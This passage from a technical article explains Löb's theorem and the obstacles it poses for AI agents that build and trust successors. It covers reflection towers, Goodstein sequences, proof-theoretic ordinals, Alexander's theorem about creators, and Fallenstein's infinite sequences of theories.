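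Fallenstein and Soares get the same result for their agent, which compares each action with a fallback. If the agent and its successor use the same theory, and that theory proves the soundness schema for these comparisons, then that theory also proves that every action in every situation is at least as good as the fallback, which would be true only if the fallback were the worst possible policy.

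The schema makes a single statement about all numbers n, ∀n (□φ(n) → φ(n)), but Löb's theorem still applies. A proof of ∀n φ(n) yields a proof of each instance, so the theory proves □(∀n φ(n)) → ∀n □φ(n). Combined with the schema, this gives □(∀n φ(n)) → ∀n φ(n), so the theory proves ∀n φ(n) by Löb's theorem.

Restricted trust is harmless only if the robot could already prove that every action on the list is safe, in which case the builder doesn't need that trust.

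*Fixed-Point Theorems and the Ethics of Radical Transparency* (2025) treats this as a security problem. If a policy can establish that a claim would be correct if the policy accepted it, the policy ends up accepting the claim. An attacker could therefore construct a risky claim that becomes true once the policy accepts it. The argument makes the demanding assumption that the policy's acceptance obeys the derivability conditions. A decision procedure that does not reason about its own acceptance in this way would not satisfy that assumption.

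Löb's proof uses nothing about □ except D1, D2, D3 and the diagonal lemma. A builder therefore cannot avoid the theorem by replacing "proved" with "certified" or "verified", unless the new notion fails D1, D2 or D3. These conditions are so weak that even the property of being a sentence satisfies all three, as another exercise in *The Unprovability of Consistency* shows.

### Accepting one proof and endorsing them all

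The builder can safely reuse a finished proof from the robot because the proof was complete before the builder accepted it, so no line of it can depend on that acceptance. But an endorsement given in advance also covers proofs that use the endorsement as a premise. The twelve lines above are such a proof, because the endorsement in line 8 covers every proof of φ, and line 12 completes a proof of φ that relies on line 8.

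In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, Weaver objects that the implication □φ → φ is circular. Here □φ means that φ has a perfect justification, which need not be a proof in any fixed theory. Weaver argues that someone who has actually proved that φ is provable in this sense should be able to infer φ. The implication, however, affirms the validity of all proofs, including those that use it.

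This suggests replacing the implication with a rule for inferring φ from a proof of □_R φ. For PA, the rule adds no new theorems. If PA proves □_PA φ, then □_PA φ is true because PA is sound, so PA already proves φ.

The rule resembles the implication but applies only when □φ is already a theorem. The implication also works when □φ is only a hypothesis, and Löb's proof needs this. Line 7 states that □φ follows from □L, though neither has been proved at that point, and line 9 then moves from □φ to φ. The rule does not permit that step, so if it replaces line 8, the derivation stops at line 7.

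In a consistent theory that proves or refutes every sentence, following the rule would be equivalent to proving □φ → φ. If such a theory followed the rule but refuted the implication, it would prove both □φ and "not φ", because an implication is false only when its premise is true and its conclusion is false. The rule would then give φ, which is a contradiction, so the theory must prove the implication. But by Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, every consistent theory of the kind a robot could use leaves some sentences undecided, so such a theory could follow the rule without proving the implication.

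The rule can make a consistent theory inconsistent. For example, the theory of the robot by the pumps proves □_R ⊥ but not ⊥. If the rule is added, the robot can infer ⊥. A builder should therefore use the rule only with a theory that proves a proof exists only when it does.

Even where the rule is safe, it does not let the builder approve a robot before launch. The builder knows from the robot's code that if the robot does b, then □_R(b → G). This has the same form as line 7, with □_R(b → G) depending on a hypothesis. The builder does not yet know which action the robot will take, so it has no proof of □_R(b → G) for any particular b and cannot apply the rule.

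### The car that took the slow route

A machine can prove an instance of the soundness schema even though nobody gave it one as an axiom. In an introduction reproduced in MIRI's *New report* (2015), Patrick LaVictoire says the institute is interested in the theorem because self-reference arises when an algorithm considers its own output as part of the universe. The LessWrong post *Agency and the unreliable autonomous car* gives an example.

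A car can take a fast route and arrive at 1 pm, or a slow route and arrive at 2 pm. It has an accurate map and an accurate model of its own program. The program lists every sentence of the form "if the car takes FAST, it arrives at x, and if it takes SLOW, it arrives at y", where x and y can each be 1, 2 or 3 pm. It shuffles the list and, for each sentence in turn, searches for a proof of up to one million characters. As soon as it finds a proof, it takes the route with the earlier arrival time in the proved sentence.

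The first sentence on the list happens to be P: "if the car takes FAST, it arrives at 3 pm, and if it takes SLOW, it arrives at 2 pm". The car reasons as follows.

1. Suppose that P has a proof. The search will find it, and the program will choose SLOW, because 2 pm is earlier than 3 pm.
2. According to the map, the car will then arrive at 2 pm, so the second half of P is true.
3. The car will not take FAST. In logic, an implication with a false premise is true, so the first half of P is true as well.
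4. Therefore, if P has a proof, then P.

By Löb's theorem, the car can now prove P. It finds the proof, takes the slow route and arrives an hour later than it could have.

Everything the car has proved is true, including P, which holds because the car never takes the fast route. A proof that the car's theory is sound would therefore not have warned its builder of the problem, which comes from how the program uses its theorems. The program compares the routes using two implications, and its choice makes the premise of one of them false. The tunnel robot's rule avoids this defect because the robot acts on a proof of b → G only by doing b, which makes the premise true.

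Several readers blamed the word "if" for the car's mistake. The programmers wanted to know what would happen on each route, and the "if" of formal logic does not express that. The author agreed that this was the central problem. This mismatch explains why the proof of P leads to a bad choice, but Löb's theorem is still needed to explain why the car can find a proof of P.

JBlack, a commenter on the post, found a flaw in the original program, which searched for a proof that each sentence was consistent with the car's model of the world. No sentence is consistent with an inconsistent theory, so any such proof would also show that the car's own theory is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, if that theory is consistent, the car would never find such a proof. The author changed the program to search for a proof of the sentence itself.

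The same discussion produced a more serious objection. Löb's theorem concerns proofs of any length, but the car considers only proofs of up to a million characters. In step 4 it can therefore establish only "if P has a proof of at most a million characters, then P". The twelve-line argument doesn't apply to that claim as it stands, because a proof that a short proof exists may itself be too long. The author conceded that the limited case is "more finicky" and referred to work by Critch on a bounded form of the theorem. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) restates a bounded form under a weaker assumption about the efficiency of proof checking. Bounded forms hold only if the limit is high enough, and the post contains no calculation to show that a million characters is. It explains how a machine could reason its way to the slow route, but doesn't establish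 that this particular car would. The author put the chance that the technical argument is correct at about 85 per cent.

### What a way out could give up

The conflict proof depends on several assumptions, and a builder that wants to remain consistent has to give up at least one of them.

- The robot accepts every theorem of the builder. The builder could settle for a robot with a weaker theory, or require only that the robots' theories never fall below some fixed base.
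- The builder's trust is a theorem of B, and the builder acts only on theorems. A different action rule might let it approve a robot without proving □_R φ → φ. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* goes in this direction by treating trust as a belief held outside the theory.
- □_R φ covers proofs of any length. A builder might trust only proofs below a certain size.
- R contains enough arithmetic for the diagonal lemma and the three derivability conditions. In a sufficiently weak theory, or with an unusual definition of "proof", one of these can fail.
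- B and R deal in certainties. A reasoner could instead assign probabilities to sentences, including sentences about its own probabilities.

Dropping the law of excluded middle, the principle that every sentence is either true or false, would not help. Some logicians reject it for independent reasons, but none of the twelve lines uses the law, so Löb's theorem also holds in theories without it. Giving the robot axioms that no computer can recognise would not help either. D1 would no longer be guaranteed, but nobody could build the robot, because it could not check its own proofs.

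Self-reference also remains if the builder replaces proofs with an automatic test. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) uses a different construction to prove that no test that always halts can accept all improvements to a program and nothing else.

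## How much weaker each generation of robots must be

A builder can prove its robot sound if it gives the robot a weaker theory than its own. But if that robot builds another, it faces the same conflict and has to weaken the theory again. Logicians can say quite precisely how long such a line of robots can be and how much mathematics each robot loses.

### A tower of theories

Let T be a theory that contains PA and any axioms about props and pumps that all the robots need. T+1 is T with the soundness schema for T added as axioms, T+2 is T+1 with the soundness schema for T+1 added, and so on. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff use a tower of theories of this kind in their 2013 draft.

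A builder that reasons in T+3 has the soundness schema for T+2 among its axioms, so it can approve a robot that reasons in T+2. That robot can approve one that reasons in T+1, which can approve one that reasons in T. The last robot cannot approve any robot whose theory contains T, so the line ends after three robots. The builder can also skip levels and directly build a robot that reasons in T, but it cannot approve a robot that reasons in T+3 or above.

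If T is sound, every level above it is sound too. *Predicativity through transfinite reflection* (2014) points out that it is natural for someone who accepts a theory to accept its soundness schema as well. A builder could therefore move up to T+4 and approve a T+3 robot. But the builder would still be one level above its robot and would have no proof that T+4 is sound.

Logicians call the schema for single sentences local reflection. They call the version that quantifies over every number n, ∀n (□_T φ(n) → φ(n)), uniform reflection. The tower uses uniform reflection, and one of the examples below depends on it.

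T+ω is above all the finite levels and contains all their axioms. Each proof uses only finitely many axioms, so every theorem of T+ω is already a theorem of some T+n. A builder that reasons in T+ω can approve a robot at T+5 or at T+1,000,000, because the level just above the robot's contains the schema the builder needs.

However, this builder cannot prove in one theorem that T+n is sound for every n. Any proof in T+ω is also a proof in some T+n, so such a theorem would be a proof in T+ω of its own soundness, which Löb's theorem rules out. The builder must therefore choose a particular n before launch. It cannot approve a robot that will read n off a dial on arrival, even though it could approve the robot for each setting. If it picks a million, its first robot can have at most a million successors.

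### Counting down from infinity

Ordinals extend the counting numbers, and ω is the first infinite ordinal, coming after 0, 1, 2 and all the other finite numbers. It is followed by ω+1, ω+2 and so on, then by ω+ω, also written ω·2, and much later by ω² and ω^ω. The tower has a theory for each of these ordinals, so T+(ω+1) adds the soundness schema for T+ω.

Every count down through the ordinals stops, although counting up never does. The only ordinals below ω are the finite numbers, so the first step down from ω lands on some finite n, and at most n steps remain. A count that starts at ω·2 might first drop to ω+50, take fifty more steps to reach ω, and then drop to a finite number, perhaps a trillion. When a count starts at ω or above, nobody can set a limit on its length in advance.

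Each robot in the tower has a lower level than its builder, so every line of robots ends, whatever level the first builder starts from. A higher starting level still gives the line more freedom. A builder at ω has to fix the number of remaining generations immediately, while a builder at ω·2 can leave that choice to a distant successor.

An engineer need not worry much about running out of levels. The axioms of T+n take little more space to write down for n = 10¹⁰⁰ than for n = 10, and no real line of robots will have that many generations. The loss of theorems is more serious, because each generation can prove fewer than the one before.

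### Goodstein sequences

The loss might matter little if it only affected statements such as Con(PA), which few robots need. Logicians wanted to know whether PA also fails to prove ordinary facts about numbers. In *Goodstein's theorem revisited*, Rathjen (2014) quotes a 1977 editor's note that mathematicians had been looking for such an example since 1931. One of the best-known examples comes from a paper Reuben Goodstein published in 1944.

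To start a Goodstein sequence, write a number as a sum of powers of 2, and write the exponents in the same way. Replace every 2 by a 3 and subtract 1. Write the result in base 3, again including the exponents, replace every 3 by a 4 and subtract 1, and continue like this. The number 3 is 2 + 1, which becomes 3 + 1, and subtracting 1 gives 3. The whole sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. If the starting number is 4, the sequence begins very differently:

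| Base | Term | Written in that base | With ω in place of the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2² | ω^ω |
| 3 | 26 | 3²·2 + 3·2 + 2 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2 |
| 4 | 41 | 4²·2 + 4·2 + 1 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1 |
| 5 | 60 | 5²·2 + 5·2 | ω²·2 + ω·2 |
| 6 | 83 | 6²·2 + 6 + 5 | ω²·2 + ω + 5 |
| 7 | 109 | 7²·2 + 7 + 4 | ω²·2 + ω + 4 |

The terms keep growing for a very long time. Whenever the last coefficient reaches 0, the next subtraction resets it to almost the current base, and the base roughly doubles before the coefficient reaches 0 again. The sequence still reaches 0, after 3 × 2^402,653,211 − 3 steps, a number with more than 121 million digits.

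Goodstein proved that every such sequence reaches 0. Changing the base does not affect the ordinal in the last column of the table, because ω replaces the base whatever it is, but subtracting 1 always lowers the ordinal. The ordinals therefore fall at every step, even while the numbers rise, and since ordinals cannot fall forever, the sequence must stop. All the ordinals in these arguments lie below ε₀, the limit of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on.

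Goodstein came close to showing that PA cannot prove his theorem. According to Rathjen, he first called his paper "A note on Gentzen's theorem", after Gerhard Gentzen's 1936 proof that PA is consistent, and included a claim of unprovability. The referee, Paul Bernays, objected that the theorem is about all descending sequences and so cannot be stated in Gentzen's system. Goodstein then removed the claim. His theorem lets the base rise by any amount at each step. As *Mathematical Incompleteness Results in First-Order Peano Arithmetic* (2021) notes, most articles on the subject describe only the version in which the base rises by 1. That version can be stated in PA, and in 1982 Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that PA does not prove it.

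### One theorem for every start

Let G(m) be the sentence "the Goodstein sequence that starts at m reaches 0". PA proves G(m) for any particular m, since a proof can calculate every term. Such a proof is far too long to write out even for m = 4, but PA also has much shorter proofs that use ordinals. Gentzen showed that PA can prove induction up to any fixed ordinal below ε₀. To prove a property up to ω^α, PA uses induction up to α on a more complicated property, so the complexity grows with each further exponent.

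*A note on fragments of uniform reflection in second order arithmetic* (2022) describes a similar construction as a simple program that takes a property and the height of the tower of exponents and prints the proof. PA can verify that such a program always works, so it proves ∀m □_PA G(m), "for every m, there is a PA-proof of G(m)". PA does not prove ∀m G(m), because a single proof has a fixed length and contains only properties of limited complexity, while the starting numbers require towers of exponents of every height.

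PA already proves ∀m □_PA G(m). A reasoner in PA+1 also has the uniform schema, which gives ∀m (□_PA G(m) → G(m)), so it can conclude ∀m G(m). Local reflection would not be enough, because it gives □_PA G(m) → G(m) only for each particular m, and PA already proves each of those G(m).

Suppose a valve in the tunnel opens when a countdown reaches 0, and the countdown is a Goodstein sequence that starts from the reading on a water gauge. A robot that reasons in PA can look at the gauge and then prove that the valve will open. It can also prove, before looking, that it will be able to find such a proof. But it cannot prove beforehand that the valve will open whatever the gauge shows, and a builder in PA+1 can. The design is impractical, because a countdown that starts from 4 would outlast the tunnel, but it shows where the PA robot is weaker. The robot can handle each individual case, and falls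 short only when it has to plan for cases it has not yet seen, as a builder must.

Adding Con(PA) to the robot's axioms would not let it prove the missing theorem, because the theorem concerns something that eventually happens. The relevant property is one-consistency, which means that whenever PA proves that some number passes a computable test, some number does pass it. *Giant and illusionary giant Goodstein principles* (2020) reports that a version of Goodstein's theorem in which numbers are written using the very fast-growing Ackermann function is equivalent to the one-consistency of PA.

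### The size of a step

Proof theorists measure a theory by the ordinals up to which it can prove induction. PA can prove induction up to every ordinal below ε₀ but not up to ε₀ itself, since that would let it prove its own consistency. PA's proof-theoretic ordinal is therefore ε₀. Georg Kreisel and Azriel Lévy showed in 1968 that adding uniform reflection to PA is equivalent to adding induction up to ε₀.

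*A mathematical commitment without computational strength* (2020) proves a restricted version of this equivalence. For one half of the proof, suppose that induction fails, so that some simple property spreads upwards through the ordinals but some ordinal below ε₀ lacks it. PA proves that this ordinal lacks the property. PA also proves induction up to that ordinal, so it proves that the property does not spread upwards. By reflection this is true, which contradicts the assumption that the property does spread.

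Once PA+1 has induction up to ε₀, it can again pass from induction up to any ordinal α to induction up to ω^α, and so reaches every ordinal below ε₁, the next ordinal after ε₀ that satisfies ω^α = α. PA+2 reaches every ordinal below ε₂, and the pattern continues. A robot one level below its builder therefore loses induction up to a sequence of ordinals, along with every theorem whose proof needs it.

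Primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA) is weaker than PA and allows induction only for properties a simple calculation can check. Kreisel and Lévy also proved that adding uniform reflection to PRA gives exactly PA. A builder that reasons in PA can therefore trust a PRA robot's proofs, but the robot cannot use most of PA's induction schema.

A builder can also weaken its robot less drastically, by restricting induction by degrees. The theory IΣₙ allows induction only for properties with at most n alternating layers of "there is" and "for every". PA combines all these theories, and it can prove each of them sound but not all of them at once. A PA builder that wants to send an IΣₙ robot therefore has to pick a finite n, as the builder at T+ω did.

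Freund (2015), in *A Uniform Characterization of $\Sigma_1$-Reflection over the Fragments of Peano Arithmetic*, expresses these steps as facts about programs. For every n ≥ 2, two claims are equivalent. The first is that whenever IΣₙ proves that something eventually happens, it does happen. The second is that a particular fast-growing function has a value for every input. IΣₙ cannot prove the first claim, so a robot that uses IΣₙ cannot prove that a program for this function always finishes. These functions outgrow anything a practical robot would compute, so the loss of strength will rarely affect a robot that only needs to prove that its scheduler halts.

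Starting with a stronger theory does not settle every such question. *Goodstein at the Second Threshold* (2026) constructs a variant of the process that always ends, but ID₂, a theory far stronger than PA, cannot prove that it does.

### A line of robots that stops too early

So far every robot has used a weaker theory than its builder. *A simple model of the Löbstacle* shows what can happen if the robots all keep the same theory instead. The robots are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and each can quit, explode or continue. Quitting gives a reward of 0 and exploding gives −10, and both end the game. If robot n continues, it gets 2⁻ⁿ plus whatever the next robot gets.

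If every robot continues, robot 0 earns 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, which adds up to 2. If robot 0 continues and robot 1 explodes, robot 0 earns 1 − 10 = −9. Sensible robots would always continue.

All the robots reason in PA. Each has a finite list of possible payoffs and pairs every payoff with every action. It goes through the pairs from the highest payoff to the lowest and takes the first action that PA proves will earn at least the paired payoff. The model is idealised, since no real program can always tell when no proof exists.

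Suppose that each robot's list runs from 2 down to 0, and that the first pair it examines is "explode" with 2. Exploding earns −10, so PA should not prove that it earns at least 2, and no robot will explode. But if PA were inconsistent, it would prove that exploding earns at least 2, and robot 1 would explode. Robot 0 can prove this conditional in PA, so if PA could also prove that robot 1 does not explode, it could prove its own consistency, which it cannot. Robot 0 therefore cannot prove that continuing earns more than −9. It can prove that quitting earns at least 0, so it quits.

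Robot 1 would have quit for the same reason, so robot 0 would have earned 1 by continuing. The line stops at robot 0, although none of the robots was dangerous.

With a different search order, all the robots continue. Suppose PA proves that every robot n first examines "continue" with a payoff just below 2¹⁻ⁿ, the total it would get if the line never ended. Now assume that PA proves that all robots continue. Then PA also proves that continuing gives each robot the payoff it examines first, so each robot's first search succeeds and all robots continue. This argument can be carried out in PA, so PA proves that if PA proves that all robots continue, then they do. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that all robots continue, and so they do.

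Here Löb's theorem lets robots trust others that are equally strong. According to the post, this is not a robust foundation, because it fails if a robot has to consider "explode" before reaching the right claim about continuing.

The tower is a more dependable repair, but it works for only a limited number of generations. Suppose robot 0 reasons in PA+3, robot 1 in PA+2, robot 2 in PA+1, and robot 3 and all later robots in PA. The robots keep the dangerous search order, and each robot's list includes its own reward for continuing. Robot 0 can prove that robot 1's theory is sound. It also knows that robot 1 will act on a proof of some payoff of at least 0, because quitting guarantees that much. So continuing earns robot 0 at least 1, and it continues. Robots 1 and 2 do the same, but robot 3 quits because robot 4 uses the same theory as it does. Robot 0 earns 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 = 1.75.

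If robot 0 reasons in PA+ω and gives robot 1 the theory PA+n, it earns a total of 2 − 2⁻ⁿ. This total increases with n but never reaches 2, so no choice of n is best.

### Alexander's theorem about creators

All the robots in the tower take their theories from one prepared series. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (Alexander, 2019) proves a similar limit without that assumption. *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law* (Alexander, 2020) gives a less formal version for artificial general intelligences (AGIs). If a truthful machine X creates a truthful machine Y, and X knows Y's code and knows that Y is truthful, then X has the higher "ordinal intelligence".

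The measure uses programs that print other programs. A program that stops without printing anything stands for 0. A program that prints only that program stands for 1, and one that prints only the program for 1 stands for 2. A program that runs forever and prints the programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on stands for ω. In general, a program stands for an ordinal if every program it prints stands for one, and its ordinal is the smallest ordinal greater than all of theirs.

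Suppose a machine is left alone and told to list forever programs that it knows stand for ordinals. The machine's ordinal intelligence is the smallest ordinal greater than all the ordinals those programs stand for. The proof of the theorem has four steps.

1. X knows Y's code, so it can write a program P that prints exactly the programs Y would list. X only has to paste Y's code into a simulator, and it never has to run the result.
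2. X knows that Y is truthful. Everything P prints therefore stands for an ordinal, and so P does too.
3. The ordinal of P is the smallest one above everything on Y's list, which is Y's ordinal intelligence.
4. X thus knows a program that stands for Y's ordinal intelligence, so its own ordinal intelligence is higher.

Ordinals cannot decrease forever, so there is no infinite sequence of machines in which each creates the next and knows the next one's code and that it is truthful. The theorem also covers a machine that rewrites itself, and one that picks its successor at random from a known set. A machine that knows its own code can print a copy of itself, but it cannot know that the copy is truthful, because it would then know that it is truthful itself.

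The limit depends on what the machines know about ordinals, not on the self-reference in Löb's proof. The argument needs no sentence that refers to its own provability, and the formal language of the 2019 paper has no signs for addition or multiplication. Alexander notes that other logicians have constructed infinite descending chains of theories, but says these exist only for weaker languages. The language of arithmetic cannot define which programs stand for ordinals. The theorem therefore does not apply to a builder that cares only whether its robots' arithmetical conclusions are true, and some lines of robots that keep their strength rely on this exception.

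### Two parents and a disputed measure

Alexander compares his result to the Knight-Darwin law in biology, which holds that no line of organisms can continue forever with a single parent in each generation. For example, plants that usually fertilise themselves occasionally cross with others. Machines might escape the limit in a similar way if two of them write a child together and each keeps its part of the code secret from the other. Neither parent then knows the whole code, so neither can write the program P, and the theorem no longer implies that the child is weaker than its parents. If the parents trust each other, they may still trust the child.

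The child still ranks below a common ancestor if that single machine created both parents and could work out the child's code and truthfulness from theirs. Alexander gives no example of a child that ranks above its parents, and claims only that his argument does not rule one out.

This would be a serious drawback for the tunnel builder, whose safety argument began with an inspection of the robot's code. A parent that sees only half the code cannot carry out that inspection, so it has to rely on the other parent's honesty and competence. The theorem does not show how it could establish either.

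Alexander presents his result as evidence against an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever more intelligent machines. An obvious objection is that his measure is not what people mean by intelligence. He accepts that a machine could be good at solving problems but poor at naming ordinals, and that "mathematical-knowledge-level" might be a better name for the measure. He defends the measure by arguing that naming larger ordinals takes creativity, pattern-matching and the ability to generalise, because each known technique eventually runs out. He also points out that the theorem ruling out endless lines does not use the measure, so it holds even if the measure is rejected.

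That defence supports the mathematics better than it supports the conclusion about an intelligence explosion. The measure counts everything a machine would establish given unlimited time, so a machine that finds a proof in a second scores the same as one that takes a century. People who expect an intelligence explosion usually mean machines that solve more problems in the time available. The theorem also applies only to designers who know that their new system will never assert a mathematical falsehood, and designers do not normally insist on knowing this.

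### What a weaker robot keeps

Alexander notes that a child may be so much faster than its parent that the parent could not feasibly simulate it. Later machines may look more capable in every practical respect while their mathematical knowledge shrinks. He compares the line of machines to the hydra game of Kirby and Paris, in which a monster appears to grow as the player cuts off its heads but always dies eventually.

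A robot at a lower level can also be better at search, but the level still matters in some cases because a stronger theory can have much shorter proofs of the same facts. For example, PA's proofs of G(m) get longer as m needs more layers of exponents, while PA+1 has one proof that covers every m.

A robot can also learn any number of facts about the tunnel that its builder never knew. Suppose its sensors report o, "prop 7 has a crack", and it derives φ from o and the axioms of R. Then R proves o → φ without the report, and the builder's proof of soundness covers that implication. If the report is correct, φ is true. The robot can therefore use better cameras and collect years of measurements without moving to a new level of the tower. If a sensor is faulty, a robot at T+1,000,000 will draw the same false conclusion as a robot at T.

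## Building equally strong robots without end

Every line of robots in the tower ends because each robot starts at a lower level than its builder and the levels run out. In their draft, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also look for lines that never end. In indefinite tiling, each agent in an endless line approves the next, and all of them trust at least a fixed base theory such as PA. A robot may still prove slightly less than its builder, as long as it can prove everything the base theory proves.

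Suppose that robot 0 builds robot 1, robot 1 builds robot 2, and so on, and that robot n reasons in the theory Rₙ.

### A tower with no bottom level

The simplest idea is to let Rₙ be PA plus the soundness schema for Rₙ₊₁, for every n. Each robot can then approve the next. The theories differ only in their index, so none looks weaker than the one before.

Exactly one sequence of theories fits this definition, even though it seems circular because R₀ depends on R₁, which depends on R₂, and so on forever. Stiennon writes up a proof of this by Will Sawin and Benja Fallenstein in *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*. A program can list the axioms of Rₙ without first listing those of Rₙ₊₁, because the axiom "if Rₙ₊₁ proves φ, then φ" needs only a description of Rₙ₊₁, which can consist of the program's own code and the number n + 1.

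The theories therefore exist, but they are all inconsistent. Let A be the sentence "at least one theory in the line is consistent".

1. R₀ proves that R₁ is consistent, because the soundness schema for R₁ covers the contradiction ⊥. So R₀ proves A. Raising every level number in this proof by one shifts it down the line and gives a proof of A in R₁, and the same shift works at every level. PA can verify this, so it proves that every Rₙ proves A.
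2. Now add A to PA as an axiom. By A, some Rₙ is consistent. That Rₙ contains PA and proves A, so PA plus A is consistent too.
3. PA plus A has now proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent, which means that PA refutes A.
4. Each Rₙ contains PA, so it also refutes A. But by step 1 it proves A.

The proof uses only the fact that each theory proves the next one consistent, which is a much weaker assumption than the soundness schema. Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, trace this more general result to Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay, who were answering a question from Haim Gaifman. The theories in a computable sequence cannot be consistent if PA can prove, for all n at once, that Rₙ proves Con(Rₙ₊₁). The same theorem also shows that there is a computable sequence of sound theories in which each proves the next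 one consistent, although PA cannot prove this about the whole sequence.

The forum post *Waterfall Truth Predicates* tries an endless descent that uses truth instead of proof. Each language in the sequence has a predicate for truth in the languages below it. The resulting theory can prove the next theory sound, so it contains the naive descent and therefore also fails.

### Herreshoff's condition

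Herreshoff's repair makes the trust conditional. For every sentence φ, Rₙ now has the axiom "if n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF and Rₙ₊₁ proves φ, then φ". As before, for every formula φ(x), Rₙ also has a single axiom of this kind that covers all numbers x.

Suppose that ZF is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe. Robot 7 can check by calculation that 7 does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF. This satisfies the condition, so robot 7 has the full soundness schema for R₈. Every other robot can do the same with its own number. But PA cannot prove that the condition holds for every n, because that statement is Con(ZF), which even ZF cannot prove. This blocks step 1 of the argument above. For each particular n, PA can still prove that Rₙ proves A, but it can no longer prove that every Rₙ does.

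To see that the new theories are consistent, work in ZF and suppose that ZF is inconsistent.

1. Some number codes a proof of a contradiction in ZF. Let n be the smallest.
2. The condition fails for n, and PA can confirm this by calculation. The extra axioms of Rₙ therefore add nothing, and Rₙ proves the same theorems as PA.
3. The condition holds for all smaller numbers. So Rₙ₋₁ is equivalent to PA+1 in the ascending tower, Rₙ₋₂ to PA+2, and R₀ to PA+n.
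4. ZF proves that every finite level of the tower is sound, so R₀ is consistent.

ZF has now proved that if ZF is inconsistent, then R₀ is consistent. Equivalently, if R₀ is inconsistent, then ZF is consistent. Suppose R₀ were inconsistent. ZF could prove this, and would therefore prove its own consistency, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem ZF would be inconsistent. Hence R₀ is consistent if ZF is. The later theories R₁, R₂, … are also consistent if ZF is, because each Rₙ proves every theorem of Rₙ₊₁.

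This line of robots never ends, and each robot proves the full soundness schema for the next. Löb's theorem does not rule this out, because no Rₙ₊₁ contains all of Rₙ. But the robots have a false belief as a result. The following argument shows that R₀ proves that ZF is inconsistent.

1. Add Con(ZF) to every theory in the line. The condition now holds for all n at once, and PA can see that it does.
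2. Suppose that R₁ plus Con(ZF) leads to a contradiction. Then R₁ proves "ZF is inconsistent". R₀ has the soundness schema for R₁, so it concludes that ZF is inconsistent, which contradicts the axiom we added. R₀ plus Con(ZF) therefore proves that R₁ plus Con(ZF) is consistent, and the same reasoning works at every level.
3. This is the naive descent again, so every theory with the added axiom is inconsistent.
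4. If Rₙ plus Con(ZF) is inconsistent, then Rₙ proves "not Con(ZF)".

So every robot in the line, not just robot 0, proves a false sentence, as the robot that waited by the pumps did.

A cleverer condition would not help. Yudkowsky reports in *The Procrastination Paradox* a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that if every theory in an infinite series extends PA and proves the next one sound, then all the theories have only nonstandard models. Their axioms hold only in number systems with extra numbers beyond 0, 1, 2 and the rest. In such a system, an extra number can serve as the code for a contradiction in ZF.

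Logicians outside AI safety have found the same trade-off. Łełyk and Walsh present a nearly identical sequence of theories, which they credit to Albert Visser, in which the condition covers all numbers up to n. Visser's theories are consistent and prove every instance of uniform reflection for the next theory, but they are not one-consistent, so they prove some false statements that something will eventually happen.

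### Sound robots with limited trust

A builder can have an endless line of sound robots if each robot has to prove only that the next is consistent, rather than sound. In *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, Fallenstein replaces the soundness schema with a consistency statement. Rₙ is now PA with one extra axiom, "if n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Rₙ₊₁ is consistent". ZFC is ZF with the axiom of choice.

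The consistency proof works as before, with Con(PA), Con(PA + Con(PA)) and so on in place of the levels of the tower. This time soundness follows too, because the one extra axiom of each Rₙ is true if every Rₙ₊₁ is consistent, and the other axioms of Rₙ all come from PA.

Consistency is enough to justify trusting a proof that every number passes a computable test, as in the register game. Fallenstein gives "do not destroy the world" as an example of a goal of this form, provided that a bounded computation can determine what happens before any given time. If Rₙ₊₁ proves that an action achieves such a goal, Rₙ can conclude that the action achieves it.

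Fallenstein and Soares extend the method to agents that add up rewards over time. Each step brings a reward between 0 and 1, and later rewards are discounted so that even an endless future has a finite maximum total. The agent wants to prove that an action earns at least as much total reward as the fallback. It can split this claim into infinitely many finite ones. For any cut-off times s and s′, the action's rewards up to s, plus the largest possible rewards after s, must be at least the fallback's rewards up to s′. If a program can calculate the rewards, the discounts and the sum of all the discounts, each comparison is a calculation, so the whole claim again has the form that Rₙ can trust.

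Each robot in this line is still strictly weaker than its builder, because Rₙ proves Con(Rₙ₊₁) and Rₙ₊₁ does not. But the loss is much smaller than in the tower. The theories' proof-theoretic ordinals never rise along the line, and since ordinals cannot keep falling forever, they stay the same from some robot onwards. Fallenstein conjectured that they all equal PA's ordinal but had not had time to check. Alexander's theorem about creators does not apply here, because these robots reason only in the language of arithmetic.

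Recent results show more exactly how far this approach can go. A 2-consistent theory is one-consistent, and any claim it proves of the kind "from some moment on, the pumps will never stop again" is also true. According to Łełyk and Walsh, there is a computable sequence of one-consistent theories in which each theory proves that the next is one-consistent. But Fedor Pakhomov and Walsh proved that no computable sequence does the same for 2-consistency.

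The proof resembles the argument against the naive descent. Let D be the sentence "there is a computable sequence of theories, each of which proves the next 2-consistent, and its first theory is 2-consistent". Assume D, and remove the first theory, R₀, from such a sequence. In the remaining sequence, each theory still proves the next 2-consistent. This fact has the form "for every n there is a proof of a certain kind", and a 2-consistent theory is consistent with every truth of this form, so R₀ is consistent with it. R₀ also proves that R₁, the first theory in the remaining sequence, is 2-consistent. R₀ plus D is therefore consistent, so D implies its own consistency with the base theory. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the base theory refutes D.

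The argument fails for one-consistency because a one-consistent theory need not be compatible with all truths of the form "for every n there is a proof". Łełyk and Walsh also found exceptions to the ban on 2-consistent lines among lists of theories that no program can generate, but no robot could use such a list to find its successor's theory.

### One theory with an unknown number

Fallenstein also found a way to give every robot in the line the same theory. This theory, K, is PA with an extra symbol κ that stands for a natural number. No axiom of K fixes which number it is. In place of the soundness schema, K has one axiom for each formula φ(κ):

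If κ > 0 and K proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

The builder and the robot both reason in K, so the robot can use everything the builder has proved. But when the builder relies on a theorem the robot has proved, the builder has to lower κ by one.

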